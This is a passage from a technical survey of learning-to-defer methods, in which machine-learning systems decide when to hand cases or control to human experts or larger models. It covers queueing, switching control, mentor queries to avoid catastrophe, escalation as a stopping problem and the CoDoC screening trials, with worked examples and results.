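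In these simulations, every deferred case is equally tiring, and the expert recovers only between sessions. A rejector tends to send people the difficult cases, which probably tire them faster than an ordinary mix would. A fatigue curve measured on ordinary work could therefore overstate how many deferrals an expert can handle well.

### Experts who change over time

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the expert's accuracy change over time without assuming a cause. The optimal rule is the usual one, with the expert's accuracy at time t in place of a fixed accuracy. Because accuracy depends on the time and not on earlier deferrals, the system can decide each case separately. The model can describe a radiologist who is less accurate before lunch, but not how her accuracy changes if she is given sixty scans instead of twenty.

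One version of Mou and colleagues' method learns a separate deferral score for each time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and one of its inputs is whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts based on the accuracy curves of three real annotators. With the three experts, a system that ignored time was right on 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of images, and the recurrent version on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, although the smallest gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

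Most of the improvement came from learning how an expert's accuracy usually varies over a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's correctness lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped somewhat more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.58 points when one expert's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. A hospital that wanted these gains would first need records of how its own radiologists' accuracy varies through the day.

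In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers based the expert's drift on a study of radiology residents over a working week. The system's average AUROC, a measure of how well its scores separate images with a finding from those without, rose from 0.792 to 0.836. But the researchers had exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

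The system can observe the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring after the expert performs poorly for a while, it cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that the system could occasionally defer a case to check.

### When the rejector is unsure

All these methods rely on estimates of who is more likely to be right, and a poorly fitted rejector can get this wrong. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, let the rejector return a set of options instead of a single choice. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right option with a chosen probability. In a common version, the designer measures how poorly the model's scores fit the right option on each held-out case. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest misfit. For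 a new case, the set contains every option whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

A rejector's options are the classifier and the expert. If the set contains both, the rejector cannot reliably determine which is better, and the system can abstain or look for a consensus between them. Fang and Nalisnick report that both approaches improve over the standard method on CIFAR-10.

Verma and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose a group of experts to consult when the system defers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies it to the classifier, producing a set of plausible labels. If the set contains only one label, the system accepts the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it chooses an expert using records of which labels each expert tends to confuse. The method does not require training a rejector, and the team can add an expert by supplying a record of that expert's past answers.

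The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so the error rate on the cases that the system keeps can be well above 10%. Suppose half of all cases get two labels, one of which is always right, and the other half get a single label that is wrong 20% of the time. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but the system acts alone on the single-label cases, where its error rate is 20%. The guarantee also assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their statistical pattern, so a rejector calibrated on a fresh expert's answers loses the guarantee as the expert tires.

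### Queues

Even an accurate and well-rested expert may have other cases waiting. Researchers have tested workload limits in fraud detection, but these limits treat a review at a quiet moment the same as one that has to wait behind a backlog.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put the queue into the deferral decision. In each round, at most one case arrives, and a language model answers it with one of n levels of confidence. The system can release the answer or add the case to a queue of limited capacity. The experts then clear a random number of cases before the next round. K and c are again the costs of an error and a review, and w is the cost of keeping one case in the queue for one round. If b cases are already waiting, the cost of the round is

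w·b + c·1{the system defers} + K·1{the system releases a wrong answer}.

Let p_j be the probability that the language model is right at confidence level j, and let V(b) be the lowest expected cost of all later rounds if they begin with b cases in the queue. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of K(1 − p_j) plus the average of V over the queue lengths that might follow. Deferring has an expected cost of c plus the average of V with the extra case in the queue. The waiting cost for the current round is the same in both, so it cancels. Define the marginal cost of deferral as

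M(b) = c + E[V(next queue, if the system defers)] − E[V(next queue, if it releases)].

This is the cost of the review plus everything the extra case adds to later costs. Deferral is cheaper when K(1 − p_j) > M(b), which rearranges to

p_j < 1 − M(b)/K.

The rule has the same form as Chow's, with the marginal cost in place of a fixed review cost.

Suppose the last payment of the day has just arrived, the analyst clears one payment per minute, and the queue holds at most eight payments. An error costs 100, a review costs 5, and keeping a payment in the queue costs 5 per minute. If the queue is empty, the analyst can start on the new payment at once, so the marginal cost is 5 for the review. If seven payments are ahead of it, the new one waits seven minutes, and the marginal cost is 5 + 35 = 40.

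| Payments already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 8 (queue full) | no deferral possible | never |

If the model has a 90% chance of being right about a payment, the payment goes to the analyst when the queue is empty but not when three others are waiting. Adding a payment to a backlog of a given size can cause more total delay earlier in the day, because it also holds up payments that arrive later.

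This rule minimises the total cost, but it lets more errors through at the busiest times. When the queue is full, the system releases every answer, even one with only a 10% chance of being right, because the paper's model has no option to refuse a case or hold it elsewhere. The model also assumes the experts have the same chance of clearing cases in every round, so it does not cover an expert who has gone home for the night.

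### Learning from late and selective labels

Applying the rule requires knowing how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the most common one. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two language models was right only 79% of the time on a set of medical exam questions, and the smaller one only 68%.

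The system can learn these accuracies from the experts' reviews, but it gets labels only for the cases it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. Suppose the language model is right 70% of the time at some confidence level and the threshold is 0.80, so the system should defer. There is a 17% chance that the model is right in all of the first five cases reviewed. A system that relies on the plain average would then estimate the accuracy at 100% and release every later answer at that confidence level. It would get no more labels there, so it would never correct the estimate.

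An estimate that is too low is less harmful, because the system keeps deferring and the new labels correct the estimate. A backlog adds to the problem, because the system keeps making decisions while the reviews that would reveal an error wait in the queue.

The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, KL-PBD, avoids this trap by using pessimistic estimates. For each level of confidence, it finds the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the completed reviews, and it applies the queue rule as if that were the true accuracy. If the language model was right in a fraction p̂ of N reviews, the estimate is the smallest q, no greater than p̂, for which

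N · kl(p̂, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

T is the total number of rounds, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

kl(p̂, q) = p̂·log(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂)·log((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)),

which measures how badly an accuracy of q would fit the observed results.

With 100,000 rounds, five correct answers out of five give an estimate of 6%. The language model would need 63 correct answers in a row for the estimate to reach 80%, which is practically impossible if its true accuracy is 70%. If a backlog lowers the threshold to 60%, 28 in a row are enough. The algorithm therefore gathers fewer labels when the experts are busy.

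Pessimism can also cause the opposite mistake. The algorithm uses its low estimates to predict how many cases it will defer later, so it may overestimate future congestion. It can then overestimate the marginal cost and release an answer it should have deferred.

Saketos and colleagues evaluate the algorithm by its regret, the expected total cost it incurs over T rounds beyond that of the best policy that knows the accuracy at every level. If each accuracy is at least γ away from the relevant thresholds, except for exact ties, where both choices are equally good, regret grows no faster than n·log(T)/γ. Without that assumption, it grows no faster than √(nT), up to logarithmic factors. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and √T by 10, so regret per round shrinks in both cases. They prove that no algorithm can improve much on these rates.

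A system with low regret can still make many errors, because regret compares it with a policy that sees the same confidence levels. If those levels are a poor guide to which answers are right, that policy will perform poorly too.

In simulations with two small Qwen language models, a policy that treated 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right was competitive with KL-PBD on mathematics problems. On the medical questions, its regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant that had the lowest regret in every test. A version that used plain averages had the lock-in problem described above. Accounting for the queue did not help when experts cleared every deferral before the next round, but it usually reduced regret substantially when they were slower.

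Lykouris and Weng (2025) had already studied congested human review. Saketos and colleagues say that Lykouris and Weng's system trains a classifier while it operates, decides which cases to admit for review, and chooses the order in which they are reviewed. As in KL-PBD, labels come only from completed reviews. Saketos and colleagues instead keep the language model fixed, and their system does not control the review order. In their model, every waiting case adds the same penalty, so the order does not affect the total penalty for waiting. It would matter if some cases did more harm than others while they waited.

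The regret bounds in the two papers are also hard to compare directly because their benchmarks differ. Lykouris and Weng's benchmark uses average arrival and review rates and assumes that reviewers handle every admitted case immediately. Saketos and colleagues' benchmark is subject to the same kind of queue as their algorithm, so their regret measures only the loss from having to learn the language model's accuracy.

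### When the reviews are wrong

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. If they are not, the deferral rule can subtract the expert's error rate, as the basic threshold rule does. The threshold becomes 1 − M(b)/K − q_j, where q_j is the expert's error rate for cases at confidence level j. With a marginal cost M(b) of 40, an error cost K of 100 and an expert who errs 12% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

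Learning is harder to fix because the system uses the expert's answers as labels. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the language model is right 90% of the time, the expert is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on about 80% of cases (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12), so the system would estimate the model's accuracy at 80% and defer too often. If the expert tends to make the same mistakes as the model, the estimate could be too high. More reviews would not correct either estimate, and KL-PBD's pessimism accounts only for having too few reviews.

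*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the true outcome becomes known after every case, whether or not the system consulted an expert. That is reasonable for weather forecasts but not for loans, since a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When outcomes are known, the system can learn to correct an expert's predictable errors. Suppose a forecaster is always about three degrees too high, with an average squared error of 10 before correction and 1 after it. If the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 4 and consulting the forecaster adds a penalty of 1, the forecaster is worth consulting only if the system corrects the answer.

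Here too, the system can stop gathering information too early. While it is still learning how to correct a useful expert's answers, that expert looks too expensive, and if it stops buying the answers, it cannot improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm bounds the total error from unfinished corrections and favors experts whose corrected error might still turn out to be low. Under their assumptions, its regret grows no faster than √T·log(T + 1). On four test datasets, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. Experts in this model answer as soon as the system pays them, so the total cost does not account for waiting time.

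## Theory: switching control during a task

In the queueing model, deferring one payment could delay later ones, but it did not affect which payments arrived. An agent's actions during a task, however, change the cases it will face. If a driver moves into the left lane, the next decision concerns whatever is ahead in that lane. The training losses for single cases have no term for such effects, because they treat every case as a separate draw from the same source.

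The Markov decision process, which FALCON used to track an expert's workload, can also describe a whole task. The state might be the car's lane and the objects ahead of it. Each action has a cost. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the lowest expected cost over the whole task, which can mean a higher cost now to reach a better state later.

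### Choosing who acts

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, split each step into two layers. In the first, a switching policy looks at the state s_t and at who controlled the previous step, d_{t−1}, and picks who acts now, d_t. That agent, human or machine, then picks the action a_t according to its own habits. In the second layer, the environment responds to the action in the same way whoever took it. The total cost of a task is

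Σ_t [ c_env(s_t, a_t) + c_control(d_t) + c_switch(d_t, d_{t−1}) ].

The first term is the harm an action does, such as hitting a stone. The second is a penalty for having that agent in control for one step, which for a human mostly reflects time and attention. The third is a penalty for switching control. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues include it because each handover adds to the person's mental load, so of two otherwise equally good patterns with the same amount of human control, the one with fewer switches is better.

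Let V_t(s, d) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward if the state is s and d controlled the previous step. Then

V_t(s, d) = min over d′ of { c_control(d′) + c_switch(d′, d) + Σ_a p_{d′}(a | s) · ( c_env(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′, d′)] ) },

where p_{d′}(a | s) is the probability that agent d′ takes action a, and s′ is the next state. A computer can solve this by starting at the last step, where nothing follows, and working backwards.

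### When to hand back

Suppose a task has 100 steps and starts under machine control. Human control costs 2 a step, and the human makes no errors. Machine control has an expected error cost of 1 on each ordinary step and 30 on each of two hard steps, the 21st and the 26th. Each switch costs 8.

A rule that looks only one step ahead hands control to the human at the 21st step, because 8 + 2 is less than 30. At the 22nd, it keeps the human in control, because 2 is less than the 8 + 1 for handing back. The comparison is the same at every later ordinary step, so the machine never gets control back. The rule would hand back control only if a switch cost less than 1, the saving on a single step.

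A planner adds up the savings from using the machine over several steps. With n ordinary steps left and no more hard ones, keeping the human in control costs 2n and handing back to the machine costs 8 + n, so the planner hands back when more than eight ordinary steps remain. There are only four ordinary steps between the two hard ones, and using the machine for them would take two switches and cost 16 + 4 = 20, compared with 8 for leaving the human in control.

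| Rule | Steps under human control | Switches | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 0 | 0 | 158 |
| Look one step ahead | 80 | 1 | 188 |
| Hand back after every hard step | 2 | 4 | 134 |
| Plan ahead | 6 | 2 | 122 |

The one-step rule is right to call the human at the 21st step, yet it ends up costing more than never calling anyone.

The planner in this example has the locations of the hard steps in advance. If instead each step of a long task has some independent chance of being hard, and the system can detect a hard step only on reaching it, the machine should get control back when that chance is below 1 in 16. At that point, the expected number of ordinary steps before the next hard one is more than 16.

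### Learning the switching policy

Usually no one knows in advance how a particular person drives or how the road will change. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2-MC, learns both over repeated episodes, but a designer has to supply the three costs. Before each episode, it counts how often each agent has taken each action in each state, and how often each next state has followed each action. It gives each frequency a margin of error that narrows as observations accumulate. It then finds the switching policy with the lowest cost under the most favourable values within those margins, and uses that policy for the episode.

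The optimism serves to gather information. An agent the system has rarely observed might be very good, so the system gives it a turn to find out. Similarly, KL-PBD, the queueing algorithm, was pessimistic about the language model because deferral produced the labels in that setting.

The algorithm's regret against the best switching policy grows roughly as √T over T steps. With S states, A possible actions, D agents and H steps in an episode, its regret bound is H·S·√(A·T), leaving out constants and logarithms. UCRL2, a general-purpose algorithm that ignores the two-layer structure, has a bound of H·S·√(D·T). With one human and one machine (D = 2) choosing among three actions (A = 3), the specialised algorithm's bound is slightly worse than UCRL2's.

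The two layers help when several teams work in the same environment. UCRL2-MC estimates the road separately from the drivers, so N teams can pool what they learn about the road, though each team still has to learn about its own human. The regret from learning about the road then grows with √N, whereas UCRL2's total regret grows with N.

The experiments used simulated drivers on a simulated three-lane road. The penalty was 2 for driving on grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on roads without traffic. The simulated human chose lanes using noisy estimates of these penalties and did better than the machine in heavy traffic. Over 20,000 ten-step episodes, UCRL2-MC learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human on busy ones. Its regret was about the same as UCRL2's for one team and clearly lower for ten teams that shared road data.

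These simulated humans drive the same way whether they have been steering for an hour or took the wheel a second ago. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that real people often don't, and the same concern applies to robots that humans take over. The switching cost penalizes the handover but leaves the person's skill unchanged. In the 100-step example, suppose the human errs as often as the machine for the first three steps after taking over. Handing over at the hard step then costs 8 + 2 + 30, which is worse than leaving the machine in control. Handing over three steps earlier would add 6 to the cost of those ordinary steps and avoid the 30.

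The assumption is safer when the expert is another model. Chen, Du and Mguni (2024), in *All Language Models Large and Small*, trained a switch that decides when a small language model should hand control to a large one in text-based tasks, with either a penalty for each call or a fixed limit on calls. In one task, the agent had to get through a hallway to a workshop and build a circuit there. As the limit was lowered, the switch concentrated its calls in the hallway, because an agent that never left the hallway could not use help in the workshop. Chen and colleagues report cutting GPU use by up to 30%. Their switch learns only when to call the large model. In the formal description, the large model gives up control according to a random rule.

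### Deferring before trouble arrives

The hard steps in the 100-step example come at fixed times regardless of earlier decisions, but in medicine, earlier treatment helps determine whether a crisis occurs. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) considers a hospital that receives a treatment policy trained elsewhere and may not be allowed to retrain it. The hospital has records of how its own clinicians treat patients and wants to know when to defer to them.

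Their method, called SLTD, compares deferring now with deferring one step later. Let V_machine be the expected long-term outcome if the machine treats the patient at this step, and V_expert the outcome if the clinician does. Both assume that the system will go on deferring by its own rule afterwards. With a charge of c for the clinician's time, the system defers when

P( V_machine < V_expert − c ) > τ.

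The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. SLTD fits a range of plausible models to the records, with separate dynamics for each time step, and calculates the share of models in which waiting is worse. The designer sets the safety threshold τ.

One test used an artificial disease with eight states. Only state 6 was harmful, scoring −5, while every other state scored +1. The machine's policy made bad choices in states 2, 3 and 4, which raised the chance of reaching state 6 later. Suppose a bad choice in state 3 raises that chance from 10% to 60%. The immediate score is still +1, so a rule based only on the next reward would not defer. But the choice lowers the expected score by 3 points (an extra 50% chance of losing 6), so deferring is worthwhile if 1 point is deducted for the clinician's time. SLTD deferred in states 2 to 4, while its one-step variant deferred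 only on reaching state 6.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the method on a diabetes simulator and on two treatment questions drawn from the records of 32,960 HIV patients. Higher scores are better, and the scores exclude the penalty for deferring.

| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | One-step variant | SLTD | Steps SLTD deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial disease | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 51% |
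| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, drugs for another viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

Looking ahead made almost no difference for diabetes, where insulin acts quickly, but it mattered a great deal for HIV, where a poor drug choice can breed resistance that appears months later. On the first HIV question, SLTD did about as well as the expert while deferring to the expert on a third of the steps. Allowing for uncertainty about the dynamics was essential to this result; a version that relied on a single fitted model scored 9.3.

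No clinician took part in these comparisons. The diabetes "expert" was another trained policy, and the HIV experts were recommended therapies. SLTD also penalizes each step under expert control but not switching, so it could switch control of a patient's treatment between the system and the expert more often than a hospital would accept.

### Asking to avoid irreversible harm

UCRL2-MC learns about an agent by letting it act, and SLTD needs records that include the consequences of bad choices. Neither approach helps when a mistake must not happen even once. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, and nothing distinguishes them, an agent cannot safely find the right one by trying them. It can ask someone who knows, but if it asked at every step, there would be no point in having the agent.

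Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can stop asking a mentor for help. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities over T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps with a query to go to zero as T grows.

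An assumption called local generalisation lets the agent learn from earlier answers. If inputs x and x′ are similar, the mentor's action for x′ is nearly as safe for x as the mentor's action for x. The difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, unless the mentor's policy is restricted, any agent whose queries become rare has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

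The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, with L equal to 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent guesses on about 90% of steps and is wrong on about 45% of all steps, or 450,000 times. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding disaster over the whole task.

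Quoted alone, this theorem seems to say that a safe agent can never become self-sufficient. The same paper proves the opposite for mentors whose behaviour follows a learnable pattern. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and one of two further conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a good learner to make by choosing each input in turn.
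- The class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility from the bounds on separate training, and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that they cannot concentrate too heavily on a few special cases.

Under either condition, regret and the query rate both go to zero if local generalisation also holds. With one input feature, the number of queries grows no faster than about T^(5/6). Local generalisation is still necessary because, without it, a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, however similar the earlier cases were.

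The algorithm that achieves this keeps the number of mistakes small by taking a weighted vote among candidate policies, which it updates with occasional random queries to the mentor. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

In that model, the agent only has to stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent also earns rewards, cannot return from some states, and is never reset. Regret is measured by comparing the rewards on the agent's path with those on the path the mentor would have taken, so an agent that enters a permanently bad state keeps accumulating regret even if it acts as well as it can from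 there. Under the same conditions on the mentor's policy, average regret and the query rate again go to zero.

The share of steps with a query can approach zero extremely slowly. If n numbers describe the state, the bound on queries over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, this allows queries on 3% of a million steps when n is 1 and on 53% when n is 10. When n is 10, it still allows queries on 39% of a billion steps. Plaut and colleagues describe such bounds as "only barely sublinear" and suggest that an initial set of recorded decisions could improve them.

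They also point out that the agent needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which no one knows how to build, and that a mentor may not always be available. In both papers, the mentor answers within the same time step. An agent that must wait an hour for the answer needs a safe way to wait, and in some situations doing nothing has irreversible effects.

### Escalation as a stopping problem

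In some systems, a mentor gives advice for one step and the agent continues. In others, the first agent hands over the task permanently, and the only decision is when. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies this decision for a small language model that can pass a half-finished answer to a larger one. This is an optimal stopping problem because, at each step, the small model either continues and gets more evidence about whether it is on course, or escalates and ends its part.

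Let b be the current estimate of the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. As before, K is the cost of an error, c the cost of using the expert and q the expert's error rate. Each further step by the small model costs κ, and r steps remain. If the only alternative to escalating now were to finish the answer, the small model should escalate when

b < 1 − q − c/K + r·κ/K.

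This is the basic threshold rule with an extra term for the work that escalation would save. But the small model can also continue for one step and decide again. Let W_t(b) be the lowest expected cost from step t onward. Before the last step,

W_t(b) = min{ c + qK, κ + E[W_{t+1}(b′)] },

where b′ is the estimate after the next piece of evidence. Shaikh proves that the best policy still has a threshold at every step, provided the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the answer will be right. Successive words of real text do not meet that condition.

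The optimal thresholds can differ greatly from those of the simpler rule. In a simulation with answers of 40 tokens (words or parts of words), the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for escalating and 0.002 for each token. The small model was right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The simpler rule's threshold was 0.83 at the first token, so it escalated 62% of queries there, before learning much about them. The optimal thresholds stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, where they jumped to 0.75. Waiting for another token added little to the penalty and provided new evidence, so early escalation made sense only for answers that were almost certainly wrong. The optimal policy was right on 96.0% of queries, compared with 93.4% for the simpler rule, and used less computation.

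Planning thus made the small model wait longer, but it made SLTD defer earlier. With SLTD, delay let the artificial disease progress. With the small model, delay only uses a few tokens, because Shaikh assumes the large model is equally likely to succeed whenever it takes over. A person's clarification, however, can come too late to help.

A constant threshold, tuned in advance, reached 95.8% in the same simulation, so the full calculation added little. Errors in b hurt accuracy more. Shaikh made some failing answers produce the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures did this, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often when it should have escalated more.

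Shaikh then tested a constant threshold on 257 short programming problems, using two Qwen coding models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The system estimated b from the small model's uncertainty about each token, averaged over the answer so far. This estimate predicted whether the small model would succeed no better than chance at the start of an answer (an AUROC of 0.51) and moderately well by the end (0.76).

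| System | Problems solved | Tokens generated, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Escalate after a complete answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Escalate during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |

Escalating during the answer sent 37% of problems to the large model, on average 29% of the way through. The tokens saved by abandoning bad answers made up for those the large model produced. However, the comparison counts tokens from both models equally, and the large model has almost five times as many parameters, so the saving in money or computing time could be much smaller than the saving in tokens. The test covered one pair of models and one set of problems. It also used a constant threshold, so it did not show whether the optimal schedule works better on real text.

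## Tests on recorded human decisions

Researchers can test a rejector without a live expert if they have cases that people have already judged. For each case, they need the right answer, the person's answer and the classifier's. The rejector, which doesn't see the right answer, picks either the classifier or the person. The researchers then use the answer from whichever it picked, and score the combined set of answers by accuracy or average loss.

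Suppose the classifier is right on 880 of 1,000 recorded cases and the person on 900. Both are right on 820 and both are wrong on 40, so the choice between them affects the score on only 140 cases. The person is right on 80 of those and the classifier on 60. A rejector that chooses correctly on 70% of the 140 scores 91.8%, compared with 90% for sending every case to the person. A perfect rejector scores 96%.

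The score also depends on how many cases the system defers. Ponomarev (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions*, ranks cases by the expected benefit of handing them over, so an operator can change how many are deferred without retraining the system. The paper also proposes a single number for comparing methods and works out its best possible value.

### Human labels and simulated experts

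A few public datasets contain real human answers. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. ImageNet-16H has human labels for photographs distorted with noise. Other tests use tweets that several crowd workers labelled for hate speech, or chest X-rays that several radiologists read.

Ponomarev reports better results on CIFAR-10H than earlier methods achieved. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10H, with a penalty of 0.05 per consultation. However, its main test uses a different dataset and experts whose accuracy drifts between 100% and the level of random guessing.

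Real labels have limits too. If researchers pick one of the 50 CIFAR-10H answers at random for each photograph, the expert is a different person from one case to the next. A rejector can then learn which photographs confuse people in general, but not which ones a particular person tends to get wrong. In the hate-speech data, the answer counted as correct is the annotators' majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, each agrees with the majority 84% of the time, so using one of them as the expert overstates that person's accuracy.

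Most published gains come from tests with simulated experts. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* notes that researchers usually create these experts by adding errors to the right answers. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert on CIFAR-10 was always right on some classes and guessed on the rest, so a rejector only had to recognise the class. The photograph tests of Verma and Nalisnick, the context-set tests, the FALCON results and most of the results on expert drift also rely on simulated experts.

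### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) tested deferral on real clinical decisions. Its system, CoDoC, works with a diagnostic model that the hospital cannot retrain, perhaps because regulators approved it in a fixed form. CoDoC takes only the model's confidence score as input and learns the range of scores in which a clinician should decide instead.

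Its training data contain the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each case. The aim is to maximize a weighted average of sensitivity, the share of cancers the system catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women it clears. The weight on sensitivity is λ and the weight on specificity is 1 − λ. Among women with cancer, f(z, clear | cancer) is how often a score of z occurs together with a clinician's decision to clear. The other three combinations of decision and diagnosis are defined in the same way.

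If the score is above the model's own cut-off, the model would recall the woman for more tests, so a reader can change the outcome only by clearing her. Deferral helps when

(1 − λ)·f(z, clear | no cancer) > λ·f(z, clear | cancer).

Below the cut-off, the model would clear her, and deferral helps when

λ·f(z, recall | cancer) > (1 − λ)·f(z, recall | no cancer).

Suppose that in some range above the cut-off, readers would clear 3% of all healthy women and 1% of all women with cancer. Deferring that range gains 3 points of specificity and loses 1 point of sensitivity. With equal weights, deferring is worthwhile. If λ is 0.8, the weighted gain is 0.6 and the weighted loss is 0.8, so the model should keep those cases.

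A simpler method, threshold search, tries different score ranges and keeps the one that performs best on the recorded cases. With few cancers in the data, many ranges tie, and the chosen one may do badly on new patients. CoDoC avoids this by spreading each recorded case over neighbouring scores, which gives smooth estimates of the four quantities.

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the British system, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC for either sensitivity or specificity.

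| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

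The result in the last row is the most impressive, because it improves on double reading in both columns with 0.7 reads per woman instead of 2.1. The paper's abstract reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

The evidence for replacing double reading with a single reader is weaker. Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC with the first reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. In the table, the version tuned for specificity has a sensitivity 3.2 points lower than double reading. It would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers but spare about 100 healthy women a recall. In the statistical test, a loss of up to 5 points counted as "non-inferior", but a screening programme might not accept more missed cancers in exchange for fewer recalls.

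CoDoC also outperformed both the model and the readers at an American centre whose patients were not in the model's training data. It raised sensitivity by 6.9 points over the readers, or specificity by 3.2 points, and more than halved the number of reads. Dvijotham and colleagues report gains there even when they tuned CoDoC on only 40 local cases. In another American dataset, with a different diagnostic model, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity as the readers. That test set had only about 30 cancers, so one missed cancer would have changed sensitivity by around three points.

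Threshold search and CoDoC gave nearly identical results on the British mammograms and the tuberculosis X-rays. CoDoC did better only on the second American dataset, which had just 26 cancers for tuning. So a simple rule can match the more elaborate one when data are plentiful. But threshold search also needs clinicians' recorded answers, so this comparison does not show how well a hospital would do by deferring whenever the model is unsure.

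The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial products used to decide who needs a sputum test. For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points compared with the product alone, but a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. Even if nobody screened had tuberculosis, radiologists would read 5 to 16 X-rays for each unnecessary sputum test avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a radiologist's time costs compared with a sputum test.

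CoDoC brought no improvement for the other two products, the strongest of the five. To test whether a better rule could help, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten deferral ranges and fitted them directly to the test data. This gives an upper limit on the performance of any rule based only on the score, which was very close to the performance of the products alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system, though a poor result would not rule out a benefit from a rejector that also examined the X-ray.

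Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians and the model read each case independently, and they called for prospective studies. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical. Separate studies ran trials in working screening programmes.

### DeCCaF and fraud review

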